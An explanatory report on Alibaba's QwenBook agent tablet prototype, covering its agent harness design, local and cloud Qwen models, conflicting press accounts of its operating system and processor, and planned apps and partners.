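# QwenBook, Alibaba's tablet-like agent computer

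## What QwenBook is and the ideas behind it

QwenBook is a tablet with a detachable keyboard that Alibaba Cloud, the cloud-computing arm of the Chinese internet company Alibaba, is developing for office work. It is named after Qwen, Alibaba's family of AI models, and the company writes the name as "Qwen Book". An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks over many steps instead of only answering questions, is meant to do much of the work on the machine. Wuying, the Alibaba Cloud unit that makes it, is better known for renting out computers that run in data centres. A press report made the project public in September 2026, and Alibaba showed a prototype the same week at the Apsara Conference, Alibaba Cloud's annual event in Hangzhou. According to TechNode's *Alibaba reportedly testing QwenBook as a tablet-like agent computer* (2026), the full product may not arrive until late 2026 or early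 2027. 爱范儿's *阿里、谷歌同时重做电脑，智能体PC真要来了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, gives the end of 2026 as the provisional date. As far as public reporting shows, QwenBook was still a prototype in early December 2026.

### Agents and the software around them

Suppose an office worker has an hour-long recording of a meeting and wants to email a two-page report of it to five colleagues. A chatbot can summarize the meeting, but the worker has to transcribe the recording in another program, paste the transcript into the chat window, copy out the summary, tidy it in a word processor, look up the addresses and send the email. An agent takes over those steps too. It finds the recording, starts the transcription, drafts the report, saves it as a document and attaches it to an email, deciding what to do at each step based on the result of the previous one.

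According to *豆包做手机、阿里造平板* (2026), an analysis from the Chinese business-news site 虎嗅, a chatbot can run in a web page or an ordinary app because a conversation needs no outside tools. An agent, however, needs permission to change local files, see the screen and work across applications, and the operating system controls those permissions. The site considers this the main reason AI companies have begun to build hardware.

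A language model can't do any of these things alone. It takes in text, and often images, and produces text. Other software, which developers call the harness, has to carry out an output such as "open the mail program." Qwen's documentation for Qwen CUA, a model for operating computers, describes the downloadable model as "only one part of a computer-use agent" and lists what the surrounding software must do: capture screenshots, assemble a history, check that the model's output is a valid action, execute it, and hold back sensitive actions.

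In the meeting example, one turn of this loop might start with the harness sending the model the worker's instruction, a list of available tools and a note that the transcript now exists. The model returns a request to create a document with certain text. The harness checks that the request is well formed and that the agent may write to the target folder, then creates the document and adds the result to the history for the next turn. When the model returns a request to send the email, a careful harness pauses and shows the worker the draft. A harness does this only if its developers programmed it to, so two products that use the same model can differ a good deal in reliability and safety.

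Mark Collier, head of the PyTorch Foundation, which oversees widely used AI software, drew a related conclusion at an Alibaba Cloud forum in 2026. *阿里云WAIC论坛*, by 赵, reports that Collier called the model the agent's brain but no longer the only core, and that he expected companies to use several models of different sizes and keep their agents independent of any one of them. Alibaba goes further with QwenBook, describing the operating system itself as the harness.

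### Clicks and commands

An agent can operate software in two ways. A GUI agent uses the graphical interface, as a person does. To attach a file, for example, the harness takes a screenshot, the model locates the "Attach" button, the harness clicks it, and a new screenshot shows whether the file dialog has opened. Qwen CUA works this way, taking text and screenshots as input and producing reasoning and structured actions. A GUI agent can in principle use any program a person can, including an old company portal that nobody will adapt for AI. But almost every click requires a call to the model, and an unexpected pop-up or a redesigned menu can cause the agent to make mistakes.

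The alternative is a command-line interface, or CLI, through which software accepts typed instructions. One line of text can convert the meeting recording to another format, and a second can attach the report to a message and send it. Commands are fast and exact, and the agent doesn't have to look at the screen. But they work only in programs that support them, and a wrong command can quickly delete a folder.

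Alibaba's researchers have been combining the two. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* presents an agent for phones, computers and the web, and one of its aims is to combine graphical interaction with command-line execution. The technology site The Decoder reported that an earlier model, Qwen3.7-Plus, already handled clicks and commands within the same loop. For the meeting report, such an agent could use commands to handle the files and switch to clicking in a mail program that doesn't accept commands.

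### The small model on the tablet and the large ones behind it

The prototype runs a small model on the tablet itself. 爱范儿 reports that the model has 4 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and can handle some simple tasks without a network connection. The model is small mainly because of memory. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, 4 billion parameters take up 8 gigabytes, and compressing them to half a byte each reduces that to 2 gigabytes. By comparison, Qwen CUA's files total about 807 gigabytes. Alibaba has not disclosed how much it compresses the tablet's model or how fast the model runs.

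*带着Agent逛云栖* (张, 2026) describes a workstation with a similar division of labour, sold by the data company 每日互动, another exhibitor at the Apsara Conference. A small Qwen model on the workstation recognises what the user wants and prepares the question, and a large model in the cloud does the heavy computing. The company's Zhao Tianchen said earlier attempts to fit a large model into a single office machine had made it too expensive. This is a different product, so it only suggests how QwenBook might divide its work. On a tablet, the local model might recognise "send round the minutes" as a request for the whole meeting task and then pass the drafting to the cloud model.

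For harder work, the prototype uses two models in Alibaba's data centres, Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-Flash. Qwen3.8-Max came out around the beginning of August 2026. *Is Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max China's next top AI model?* (Nusca, 2026) gives its size as 2.4 trillion parameters, 600 times that of the model on the tablet. Only 95 billion are active at a time, which reduces cost and delay, but all of them have to be stored. Alibaba tuned the model for coding, research and other long tasks. According to 北京商报's *云栖搭台 阿里AI等爆款* (2026), a Qwen project leader said at the conference that two months after release, the model's revenue from users had grown 8.5-fold compared with the previous generation, and the amount of text it processed had grown twelvefold. Alibaba uses the label "Flash" for the faster, cheaper models in the family. Coverage of QwenBook doesn't give Qwen3.8-Flash's size or release date.

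A device would use both models to save time. As an invented but plausible example, suppose the meeting task takes 40 turns of the loop, and each turn takes 15 seconds on the large model and 3 on the fast one. The task would take ten minutes on the large model alone, but three minutes if the fast model handled all but the five turns that need real judgement.

Cost is also a concern, because a simple harness resends the accumulated history to the model at every turn. Providers bill by the token, a fragment of text usually shorter than a word. If each turn sends 30,000 tokens, 40 turns send 1.2 million. At $1.50 per million, the price of Alibaba's newest flagship model, one meeting report would cost $1.80, before any charge for output or discount for repeated text. Visitors to the QwenBook stand wanted to know about token consumption, among other things, according to 财新网's *阿里发布智能体电脑等多款产品 发力基建与应用落地*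 (2026).

The risk is lower accuracy. If each turn succeeds 99% of the time and nothing corrects a mistake, all 40 succeed about 67% of the time. At 97% per turn, that falls to 30%. A harness that detects failures and retries will do better, but a model that is slightly worse at each step can still be much worse over a whole task. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on which turns go to which model, and published accounts of QwenBook do not describe how it would assign them.

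The models may also change before the device goes on sale. Alibaba made a successor, Qwen4-Max, generally available on November 16, 2026 (TechNode, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window*, 2026). It too has 2.4 trillion parameters, but according to Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026), Alibaba has not released its weights, although it released those of earlier flagships. Companies therefore cannot run the model on their own servers for confidentiality. If QwenBook ships with Qwen4-Max, test results for the Qwen3.8 models will apply more to the prototype than to the product.

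### Cloud computers and Wuying

A cloud computer is a whole machine in a data centre, with its own operating system, applications and files, whereas a model in the cloud receives a request and returns an answer. The cloud computer's programs run in the data centre, where a server draws the desktop, compresses the picture and sends it to the user's device. The device displays the picture and sends back every keystroke, tap and mouse movement. The server passes these to the application, the picture changes, and the cycle repeats many times a second. Every click must therefore make a round trip across the network before its effect appears. A delay of a few hundredths of a second hardly matters to someone editing a document, but half a second makes typing tiresome. Without a connection, the user can't reach the desktop.

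Delay matters less to an agent than to a person typing, and an agent benefits more from a machine that never sleeps. In one trial that The Decoder describes, an agent using Qwen3.7-Plus spent eleven hours building a vocabulary-learning app. A tablet doing the same would have to stay awake, charged and online throughout, whereas a cloud computer keeps working after the user closes the lid. 财闻's *阿里云首款智能体电脑Qwen Book亮相* (2026) says QwenBook can handle heavy tasks around the clock, which is more plausible if they run in a data centre than on a battery-powered tablet. The published descriptions don't make clear how much of that work would happen on the tablet. Any work done elsewhere reduces privacy, since the recording, the report and access to the mailbox must all be where the agent is working.

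Wuying has worked on cloud computers since 2020, when Alibaba Cloud presented its first, a palm-sized box that connected a screen and keyboard to a desktop in the data centre. The unit later sold access to such desktops from ordinary computers, phones and tablets, and in 2022 it added a laptop-shaped terminal, the Wuying Cloudbook. These earlier devices mainly gave access to a remote machine, while QwenBook also has a model of its own. TechNode reports that the team is defining the product and hardware in-house and building its cloud-computer technology into the device.

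### How this differs from the earlier "AI PC"

According to 爱范儿, computers sold as "AI PCs" in the two years before QwenBook appeared usually had a preinstalled chat assistant and an added neural processing unit (NPU), a chip that runs neural networks using less power than the main processor would. Alibaba supplied the model for one such product. In July 2025, Alibaba Cloud (2025) announced that a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters would go into the assistant on HP's computers in China to draft documents and summarise meeting notes.

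That assistant could have written the summary in the meeting example, but the worker would still have had to handle the steps before and after it. The local model can't account for much of the difference, because the QwenBook prototype's model has 4 billion parameters and HP's has 3 billion. The difference comes mostly from the agent's access to files and applications, its ability to keep working in the background, and the large models it can use.

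It's less obvious that an agent needs its own computer. On August 3, 2026, seven weeks before the prototype appeared, Alibaba (2026) opened a public test of QwenWork, an office agent that runs in a web browser or as a desktop program with direct access to the user's computer. 虎嗅's argument about permissions is stronger for phones, which isolate apps from one another, than for desktop computers, where an installed program can already read files and, with the user's consent, control other windows. To justify the price of a second machine, QwenBook has to do well what an ordinary program cannot easily do, such as keeping a task alive while the machine sleeps or giving the agent one consistent way into every application.

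### The evidence on QwenBook

No independent test of the device has appeared, and Alibaba has not published its processor, memory or battery specifications. The most direct evidence comes from press reports and from people who saw the prototype. The Chinese outlet LatePost published the original report, which reached English readers through the site DoNews and then TechNode. *“AI能生成什么”转向“AI能交付什么”* (庄, 2026) describes a long queue at the conference and a software engineer from Shanghai who tried the machine and said it felt like a computer really designed for AI. Such accounts establish that a prototype existed and that members of the public could handle it, but a few minutes at a stand reveal little about whether the device can finish an hour's work unattended.

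Alibaba's own description is the best source for what the company intends, but it doesn't measure how well QwenBook works. Benchmark tests measure Qwen models and agents on other machines, and a score achieved with one harness may not carry over to another. Researchers ran the security experiments on other companies' agents, so the results apply to QwenBook to the extent that its agent will have similar access to files, mail and applications. Comparable products, such as phones with built-in agents, show how app makers and buyers have responded to the idea, but they may respond differently to QwenBook because it is a work machine and has its own partners.

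## What reporters were told and shown

The first reporting on QwenBook ran from September 22 to 26, 2026. DoNews summarized the LatePost report in Chinese, and TechNode condensed that summary into three short paragraphs for English-speaking readers, so its details may differ from those in the original report.

### LatePost's claims

虎嗅 cited LatePost directly on September 23, and its account agrees with TechNode's on the main points, including the in-house hardware and the use of Wuying's cloud-computer technology. This agreement makes a translation error unlikely, but both accounts depend on LatePost's information, and neither adds a second source for it.

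Neither account names a manufacturer for QwenBook. "In-house" may well mean that Alibaba's team chooses the shape, the keys and the screens while another company assembles the machine. 虎嗅 remarks that rich technology companies can easily have contract manufacturers build AI hardware from mature designs, and that winning over app developers is harder.

TechNode describes an early-stage prototype for office work and lists six planned system apps: meeting transcription, a wiki, smart folders, email, MyNote and MyZone. According to 虎嗅, MyNote is a knowledge base, and MyZone manages memory, which for an agent usually means what it retains from one task to the next. The team is also working with Kingsoft, the Chinese company that makes the WPS office suite.

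These programs would cover nearly every step of the meeting task. The transcription app would turn the recording into text, WPS would hold the report, and the email app would find the addresses and send it. Alibaba's team would control all of them except WPS, so it could build in the agent's access from the start without asking another company. 虎嗅 thinks Alibaba put so much into its own tools because makers of popular apps have resisted outside agents. The site also sees a weakness in the approach, since most people's data is already in other companies' apps. An office that keeps its mail and files with a rival service would have to move them, or wait for that service to support QwenBook.

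LatePost reported, according to TechNode, that Alibaba planned to show a demonstration version at the Apsara Conference, and the company did so that week. The prototype used the two cloud models that TechNode had listed, and WPS was among the programs on display. LatePost evidently had good information about the state of the project in September. The release window it reported is less reliable because it depended on work the team hadn't finished.

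### The showings in Hangzhou and Hawaii

Reporters disagree about when and where QwenBook first appeared. 虎嗅 gives September 22 at the Apsara Conference in Hangzhou, while 财新网 and 财闻 give September 23 at the same event. DoNews' *高通在2026骁龙峰会展示阿里千问平板QwenBook* (2026), a short item separate from the one TechNode summarised, places the first public showing at chipmaker Qualcomm's Snapdragon Summit in Hawaii. The summit began at 9 a.m. on September 22 in Hawaii, or 3 a.m. on September 23 in Beijing.

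IT之家, a Chinese technology site with a reporter at the summit, published *阿里千问平板 Qwen Book 现身 2026 骁龙峰会，定位原生 AI 智能体电脑* (2026) 39 minutes after the summit began. The article already described the keyboard, the port and how windows behave on the screen, and it referred to the site's earlier coverage. So someone had probably seen a working machine before the event in Hawaii started, which fits 虎嗅's date.

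IT之家 is also more precise than other outlets about what the audience in Hawaii saw, reporting that Qualcomm included QwenBook in a promotional video. 爱范儿 reports only that Alibaba's Qwen team showed the product at the summit, which readers could easily take to mean that a machine was on stage. The video is good evidence that Qualcomm and Alibaba are working together, but weak evidence that the machine works, because editors can cut out waiting times and failed attempts or add the screen contents afterwards.

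At the stand in Hangzhou, 爱范儿 saw only a few apps demonstrated, such as WPS, Alibaba's workplace messenger DingTalk and its file-storage service Alibaba Cloud Drive. IT之家 also mentions DingTalk and the storage service in the machine's app centre. Neither site mentions MyNote or MyZone. Alibaba's list of partners was longer and ranged from Alipay's AI payment service to the printer maker Deli, but 爱范儿 notes that outside developers have to adapt their apps before the system can support them. In September, the integration with other companies' software was therefore still largely a plan.

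With a prototype on a stand, visitors can check that the keyboard comes off, that the screen responds, that a given program opens and that the agent can finish some task at least once. They can also judge the machine's size and feel. It is much harder to judge how often the agent succeeds. An agent that succeeds only 55% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of completing five tasks out of five, so a visitor who sees five successes can't rule out a success rate that low with the usual 95% confidence. To support a claim of 95% reliability at the same level of confidence, the visitor would have to see 59 successes in a row.

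Even that calculation is valid only if the tasks are a fair sample of office work. At a trade show, the exhibitor normally chooses the tasks, prepares the files and accounts, and provides the network. Staff can rehearse a task until they know which wording works. This wouldn't be dishonest, since a demonstration is meant to explain a product, but a buyer can learn little from a successful one about how the device would handle an untidy mailbox or an unfamiliar spreadsheet.

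Some of QwenBook's most important features are the hardest to demonstrate. A visitor who wanted to check that a task continues while the computer is closed would have to start a long job, shut the machine, and inspect the result an hour later. Checking that the local model works offline would require disconnecting the network. 爱范儿 describes the offline mode based on the prototype display, but doesn't say that its reporter tested it this way. The visitors 财新网 observed asked practical questions, such as which apps the machine connects to.

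### The hardware

IT之家 and 虎嗅 quote Alibaba's slogan for QwenBook, which translates roughly as "your first native agent computer." Some details below come from Alibaba's description of the product, and others from journalists' accounts of the prototype.

| Part | What it does | Where the detail comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | Attaches by magnets and has a large touchpad | Alibaba, through 财新网, for the magnets; IT之家 and 爱范儿 for the touchpad |
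| AI key | Calls up the AI from anywhere in the system | Alibaba, through 财新网 |
| Skill keys | Start particular functions, such as recording | Alibaba, through 财新网 |
| Stylus | Writes on the screen and recognises speech | Alibaba, through 财新网 |
| AI Island | A separate status screen for the agent's tasks | Alibaba, through 财新网 |
| Type-C port | Connects a docking station | IT之家 and 爱范儿 |

Apart from its special keys and second screen, the QwenBook resembles tablets with magnetic keyboards, styluses and docking ports that have been on sale for years. The additions mostly make the agent quicker to reach. In the meeting example, the worker could press the recording key as people sit down, then hold the stylus and say who should receive the report, without opening a program for either step. That's convenient, but a keyboard shortcut on an ordinary laptop can do much the same.

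财新网 reports that users can follow the agent's progress on AI Island, the more unusual feature, with the computer closed. 爱范儿 describes a second screen set into the back of the tablet, which stays visible when the keyboard is folded over the main screen. This second screen is almost certainly AI Island. A worker could carry the closed machine to another meeting and glance at the back to see whether the agent had finished or was waiting for an answer.

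Showing the agent's status only helps if the status is informative. A worker who sees that the agent needs approval to send an email knows to open the machine. A progress bar is less useful, because it can advance just as steadily when the agent has misunderstood the task. The September reports don't describe AI Island's messages in enough detail to tell how it would handle such a case.

### Android or Omarchy

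Outlets disagree most sharply about the operating system. IT之家 reports that official staff confirmed to the site that the system is based on Android, and DoNews also describes a customised version of Android. The Japanese site Gigazine instead names Omarchy, a version of Linux for desktop computers, as does *阿里巴巴發表 Qwen Book AI 筆電 搭載 Omarchy 系統與專屬 AI 功能* (何, 2026), an article from a Taiwanese news service.

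DoNews published its item 15 minutes after IT之家's, with the same details in much the same words: the Android base, the resemblance to Apple's macOS, DingTalk, the storage service and the docking station. The DoNews item carries a notice that an AI model generated the text automatically. It is most likely an AI-generated summary of IT之家's article, in which case the two count as a single source. The main evidence that QwenBook's system is based on Android is what unnamed staff told one reporter.

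The staff's statement is still better evidence than anything on the other side, because they were in a position to know and IT之家 attributes it to them instead of presenting it as its own guess. The interface also suggests Android. IT之家 describes a row of apps along the bottom of the screen and windows that the user can move freely. Omarchy normally uses a program called Hyprland to arrange windows side by side so that they fill the screen, and its users control much of it from the keyboard. A developer could change that appearance, so the interface alone is not proof, but an Android tablet with a desktop-style layout is the simpler explanation.

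Alibaba announced a partnership with the Omarchy project at the same conference. According to 财闻, QwenBook and Omarchy will jointly explore a new generation of desktop operating system for agents. 财闻 doesn't report Alibaba saying that the prototype runs Omarchy, or that the first version on sale will.

Android and Omarchy could also overlap in ways that would confuse a reporter. Android uses the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that manages memory and hardware, so someone who calls the tablet a Linux machine is partly right. A Wuying cloud computer could also, in principle, run Omarchy in a data centre and display its desktop in a window on an Android tablet. 财闻 describes no such arrangement, and what IT之家 saw can be explained without one. On the September evidence, the prototype used Android and the work with Omarchy was a separate plan.

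The operating system matters for the agent because an Android tablet isolates apps from one another, as a phone does. 虎嗅's argument about permissions is therefore stronger for an Android tablet than for a conventional PC. Alibaba can give its own agent privileges that third-party apps would not get. If QwenBook were a Linux laptop, the company would need a special device less.

Android would also give buyers many existing apps, including versions of DingTalk and WPS. Many are designed for phone or tablet screens and may work less well with a keyboard and several windows. Omarchy would bring desktop software and a wide range of text commands, which suit agents well, but few of the apps that Chinese office workers use on their phones. Alibaba is interested in both, and its choice could still change in a later version.

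### Alibaba's money and Omarchy

何's article makes a larger error in describing Omarchy as a system that Alibaba developed with an investment of $3 million. Omarchy is the work of David Heinemeier Hansson (DHH), a Danish programmer who set up a nonprofit, the Omacom Foundation, to fund it. DHH writes in *Omacom Foundation launches with $23.7 million* that Alibaba Cloud joined as a founding corporate patron on September 22 and pledged $1 million a year for three years. The $3 million figure comes from that pledge, which is a donation to an existing project, and most of it had not yet been paid.

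DHH's announcement describes a version of Omarchy, called Omarchy Quattro, that people were already using, so Omarchy didn't need Alibaba's money to exist. It's FOSS's *Omarchy Linux Just Got $8 Million From Tech's Biggest Names* covered the foundation when its backers had promised $8 million. The total later reached $23.7 million, and Alibaba's share was about an eighth. By then, twelve individuals, including Michael Dell of Dell Technologies and Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe, had each put in $1 million, and the hosting company DigitalOcean had pledged on the same terms as Alibaba.

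The pledge doesn't make Alibaba the owner either. The foundation holds the trademarks, pays for the infrastructure and supports developers whose open-source work Omarchy depends on. Both sides must agree to any renewal after three years. DHH's record of the pledge doesn't mention QwenBook. Omarchy's developers may well consider feature requests from a patron this large, but that wouldn't mean Alibaba developed the system.

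Within two days, Alibaba promised $3 million to Omarchy's foundation, announced joint work on an operating system for agents, and showed a new computer. A writer could have mistakenly combined these facts and concluded that the computer ran an operating system that Alibaba had paid $3 million to develop. 何 also describes a bottom row of apps and freely movable windows as features of the system. IT之家 had published matching details three days earlier, in the same article in which staff identified the system as Android.

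The same article places AI Island above the keyboard, where a user could hardly read it with the computer closed. It also dates the announcement to September 25, two or three days after the showings. These errors are minor individually, but together they are a reason to prefer accounts by people who were at the events, and to treat later articles as evidence only where they add a source of their own.

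Descriptions of the cloud models changed in a similar way. TechNode wrote that the prototype "connects to" Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-Flash. IT之家 used a word closer to "integrates," DoNews one closer to "equipped with," and 何 described the models as built in. Qwen3.8-Max can't be built in, because even at half a byte per parameter it would take up about 1.2 terabytes, many times the memory of any tablet. A buyer who believed that description might expect the machine's best model to work offline, but it needs a connection to Alibaba's data centres.

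### The processor and other missing figures

爱范儿 reported on September 23 that Alibaba had not disclosed the device's processor, memory or battery, or the speed of the chip that would run the local model. The Russian site 3DNews, citing Alibaba's news site, names the processor as the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5. Both reports could be accurate if 爱范儿 missed Alibaba's disclosure or if Alibaba published the name later.

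The Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 would fit the other evidence. Qualcomm makes it and put QwenBook in its own promotional video, which would be odd if the tablet used a competitor's processor. The chip would also support IT之家's report about Android, since Qualcomm designed the Snapdragon 8 series mainly for Android phones and tablets and sells the Snapdragon X series for laptops. But a prototype's processor isn't always the one in the finished product, and Qualcomm presented new phone chips at the same summit. Until Alibaba publishes specifications for the version on sale, the report of this chip is best treated as plausible for the prototype.

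The local model has to share memory with Android and every open app. On a tablet with 16 gigabytes, the minimum Google requires for its own new AI laptops, the model would fill half the memory uncompressed, or an eighth if compressed to half a byte per parameter. If it were uncompressed, the system might have to remove it from memory whenever the user opened several large programs, then reload it before the agent could respond.

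Battery capacity would help indicate how long the agent could work in the background. A large tablet might have a 40 watt-hour battery. If the agent's work and the network connection used 2 watts on average, a full charge would last 20 hours; at 8 watts, it would last five. Actual power use depends on how much of the work the tablet leaves to the data centre. Someone who expects to close the machine at six in the evening and find a finished report at eight the next morning would need to know which figure is closer.

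### Release date and price

The September reports agree that QwenBook was not yet ready. LatePost's window of late 2026 or early 2027 seems safer than 爱范儿's provisional date at the end of 2026. Hardware makers usually build several rounds of trial units before mass production, to find faults first in the design and then in the assembly. To meet the end-of-2026 date, a machine at an early stage in late September would have had about three months to complete these steps and get the radio and safety approvals that a tablet needs in China.

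The software could delay the product too. Alibaba had to finish at least six system apps, complete the work with Kingsoft and persuade other developers to adapt their programs. It could also release the hardware on time without some of this software and add it through updates, as is common with new devices. In that case, the agent might not be able to do all the work Alibaba described in Hangzhou until some time after the release.

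As of September 26, the outlets that covered the showings had given no price for QwenBook. 爱范儿 reported an exact sale date and a price range of $899 to $1,299 for the first Googlebooks, Google's competing laptops, but only a provisional date for QwenBook.

If Alibaba charges separately for the cloud models, buyers will pay more than the purchase price. In the earlier example, one meeting report cost $1.80 in input tokens at the price of Alibaba's newest flagship model. One such task on each of 250 working days would cost $450 a year in input tokens before any discount, or half the price of the cheapest Googlebook. Alibaba could include a monthly allowance in the price, sell a subscription or bill companies by use, but it isn't clear from the September coverage which it plans to do.

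## How Alibaba says the system works

Alibaba describes QwenBook's design with the English phrase "OS as Harness." An agent's harness is the software that gathers context for the model, offers it tools, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. On an ordinary computer, the harness is one program among many, which can use only the files and windows the operating system allows and stops when the system closes it. Alibaba wants the operating system itself to be the harness. 爱范儿 describes each part of the design as Alibaba presented it in Hangzhou. According to 财新网, Alibaba calls the way people use the machine an "intent-native" interaction system, in which the user states a goal and the system works out which programs it needs.

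In March, CnTechPost's *Alibaba to build dedicated devices for OpenClaw applications, report says* (2026) described Wuying's unannounced plans for two similar machines: the JVS Book, for office work on the move, and the JVS Box, a desktop workstation for companies. Both would use an architecture similar to that of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, keeps notes between conversations and takes instructions through chat apps. QwenBook may well be the JVS Book under a new name, since the team and the purpose are the same, although the September reports don't connect the two. OpenClaw's users already had memory, tools and remote control on ordinary computers, and Alibaba is mainly trying to make these part of the operating system.

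### Pointing at things

According to 爱范儿, a QwenBook user can point at something in a web page, file or app, and the agent identifies what they mean without a screenshot or upload. To get a chatbot's help with one paragraph of a contract, by contrast, the user has to copy it, paste it into the chat and explain where it came from. QwenBook users can also start a task by circling something or writing on the screen with the stylus.

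Alibaba hasn't explained how the system would identify the object. It could take a screenshot of the circled area and have a model read it. That works in any app, but the agent gets only what is visible, so it would miss the rest of a paragraph that runs off the bottom of the screen. The image also doesn't identify the file the words belong to.

The system could also get the text from the app. Android apps already give the operating system a tree of the text blocks, buttons and images on their screens, which screen readers use to read the screen aloud to blind users. QwenBook could match the position of the circle to a block in that tree and pass its text to the agent. If the developer had adapted the app, it could also supply the file name and the paragraph's location in the file, and the agent could then rewrite the paragraph in place.

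A tablet connected to one of Wuying's own cloud computers receives video of the remote desktop, so it has no tree to read when the user circles something there. Wuying controls the software at both ends and could have the remote machine send the missing text, but that would take extra work, and the published descriptions don't mention it.

Pointing shows what a request is about, but not what the user wants done. If a user circles a delivery clause and says "Fix this," they might mean the grammar or the date. The circled text may also contain instructions that someone else planted, an attack known as prompt injection.

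### What the system remembers

Alibaba says the operating system stores the user's projects, reference material and history of actions, along with relationships between people, so that a task can continue in another app or on another day. If a worker says "send the draft to the client," the system needs to identify the project, the client, and the person at the client's office who receives drafts.

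Ordinary computers already hold most of this information, but they keep names in the mail program, dates in the calendar and drafts in folders. An agent that runs as a normal app has to piece the connections together for each task, and a shared record would save it that work.

The harness can't send the whole record to the model at every turn of a task, though. If a year of office work leaves 20,000 entries of 100 tokens each, the record contains 2 million tokens, which is far too many. The harness therefore has to search the record and pass on perhaps twenty entries. If the search returns last year's price list instead of this year's, the agent writes a fluent document with the wrong prices, and no error message appears. Users would need a way to see which entries the agent used and to correct or delete them. LatePost's list of planned apps included MyZone, an app for managing memory, which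 might serve that purpose.

财闻 describes QwenBook as a computer that keeps evolving. This most likely refers to stored context, since a system can adapt to its owner by accumulating records while the model stays the same. Retraining a 2.4-trillion-parameter model for every buyer would be prohibitively expensive.

Alibaba has a related product for companies called Enterprise Context, which manages the data that their agents use. Chen Yusen, who heads Alibaba's QwenWork office agent, presented it at the same conference. 北京商报 reports that Chen spent more than twenty minutes explaining why such data matters and what the resulting "digital employees" could do. Unlike a personal record, a shared company record needs limits on access, because an agent working for a sales clerk shouldn't find the salary files. Alibaba hasn't announced a connection between Enterprise Context and QwenBook.

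Alibaba also hasn't said where QwenBook would store its own record. If the record were only on the tablet, the agent could use it offline, and private details would stay there until a task needed a cloud model. But an agent working in a data centre while the tablet sleeps would also need the record, so at least part of it probably has to be in the cloud.

According to 虎嗅, access to this kind of information gives AI companies a reason to build several types of device. Phones hold data about daily life, tablets hold data about work and study, and glasses can record the wearer's surroundings. Customers would also be less likely to leave, because an agent on a competitor's device would have to start without this information.

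### Programs as commands

Alibaba's "OS CLI" turns applications, cloud services, cloud computers, printers and network storage devices into capabilities that the agent can, in 爱范儿's paraphrase, discover, call and combine. Alibaba hasn't published a list of the commands or instructions for writing them. Its cloud business documents how Qwen models call tools in general, and the OS CLI probably works similarly.

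Alibaba Cloud's developer guide *什么是Function Calling?* explains that the model usually replies with a short structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments, and the application then runs the tool. On QwenBook, the operating system would presumably take the application's place. To print a report, the model would return the name of the print command, the file and the number of copies. The system would send the job to the printer and report back that the job had finished or that the paper had run out.

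Discovery matters because a list of every tool soon becomes too long. If the tablet offered 300 commands and each description took 100 tokens, the list would add 30,000 tokens to every turn. Command-line programs traditionally print their instructions on request, so the agent could start with a short list of programs and ask for details of the printer's commands only when it had something to print.

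Combining commands lets the model finish a task in fewer turns. For example, a single line can find the spreadsheets that changed this week on a storage box, extract one table from each and save the tables in a new file. The model doesn't have to look at each intermediate result.

Alibaba has already done something similar with its own services. In May 2026, Alibaba Cloud's *Model, AI infrastructure updates, AI-native platform and agent products released* (2026) announced that agents could call more than 60 of its cloud products as "skills." But Alibaba owns all of those products, so it could adapt them without persuading anyone else.

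If QwenBook's system is a version of Android, as staff told IT之家, Alibaba wouldn't have to invent a way for apps to work with its agent from scratch. Recent versions of Android include AppFunctions, which lets apps declare actions that an agent can find and use. Alibaba could build on AppFunctions or make its own equivalent. Building on it would mean less work for developers, because the same adaptation could also serve other Android devices.

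### Calling a program compared with clicking through it

Suppose the agent has to export a report as a PDF and save it in a shared folder. It can do this with one call if there is a suitable command. If it has to work through the screen, it might need eight actions to open a menu, choose the export option, select the format, find the folder, confirm, and check that the file has appeared.

Each of those actions normally needs a new screenshot and another call to the model, as described in Google's documentation for its Gemini computer-use tool. A similar Qwen model also relies on screenshots, according to its Alibaba Cloud documentation, *GUI-Plus*.

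If each turn takes four seconds, eight actions take 32 seconds and the command takes four, plus the export time in both cases. Reading the screen also uses more tokens. Recent Qwen vision models use roughly one token for each 32-by-32-pixel square, so a full-HD screenshot takes about 2,000 tokens. Eight screenshots add about 16,000, while a command and its result might need 200.

The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* describes an agent that produces batches of actions, such as several clicks, in a single turn, which can reduce the number of turns. A later click in the batch may land in the wrong place if a menu opens slowly or a warning appears. Batching therefore suits predictable screens, such as a form with fixed fields.

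Commands are more reliable than clicks partly because their failures are easier to detect. A program that can't find the folder returns an error, which the model can read and act on. After a failed click, the model has to detect from a screenshot that nothing changed. But a command can also run without an error and still do the wrong thing. For example, if the model gives the name of an old version of the report, the program exports that version.

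*UFO2*, a 2025 paper by Microsoft researchers on agents for Windows, takes a similar view of clicking. It argues that most computer-using agents remained prototypes because they were poorly integrated with the operating system, relied on screenshots in a fragile way, and disrupted the user. In the Microsoft system, a central agent divides the task among specialised agents for individual applications, which can use both the application's programming interface and its screen. The paper supports Alibaba's decision to build agents into the operating system. But models have since become much better at reading screens, so commands probably have a smaller reliability advantage than they did in 2025. Their speed advantage depends less on model quality.

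Someone has to write the commands for each app. A word processor, for example, has hundreds of functions, and its developer has to decide which ones to expose, describe them clearly enough for a model, and update the descriptions when the program changes. Alibaba has models that could click through apps without commands, but it hasn't confirmed that the tablet will use them. If it doesn't, an office whose old accounting program has no commands would still have to do the accounting part of every task by hand.

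### The announced partners

爱范儿 lists partners for common office tasks. WPS would handle documents, Alipay's AI payment service would make payments, Ugreen storage boxes would hold shared files, and Deli printers would make paper copies. The list also includes a wireless microphone and a handwriting-recognition service, but doesn't name the companies behind them. The microphone could improve the recordings the agent uses to write minutes, and handwriting recognition would let the agent read what the user writes on the screen.

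Alibaba owns about a third of Ant Group, which owns Alipay, so the clearly independent companies named are Kingsoft, Ugreen and Deli. Each can sell more of its own product if an agent uses it, and none has a large rival agent to protect.

Neither Tencent nor ByteDance is on the list, although many Chinese offices rely on Tencent's business version of WeChat or ByteDance's Feishu for messaging. Both companies have their own office agents, which compete with QwenWork. If an agent can write a report but can't send it through the messenger an office uses, a worker has to send it.

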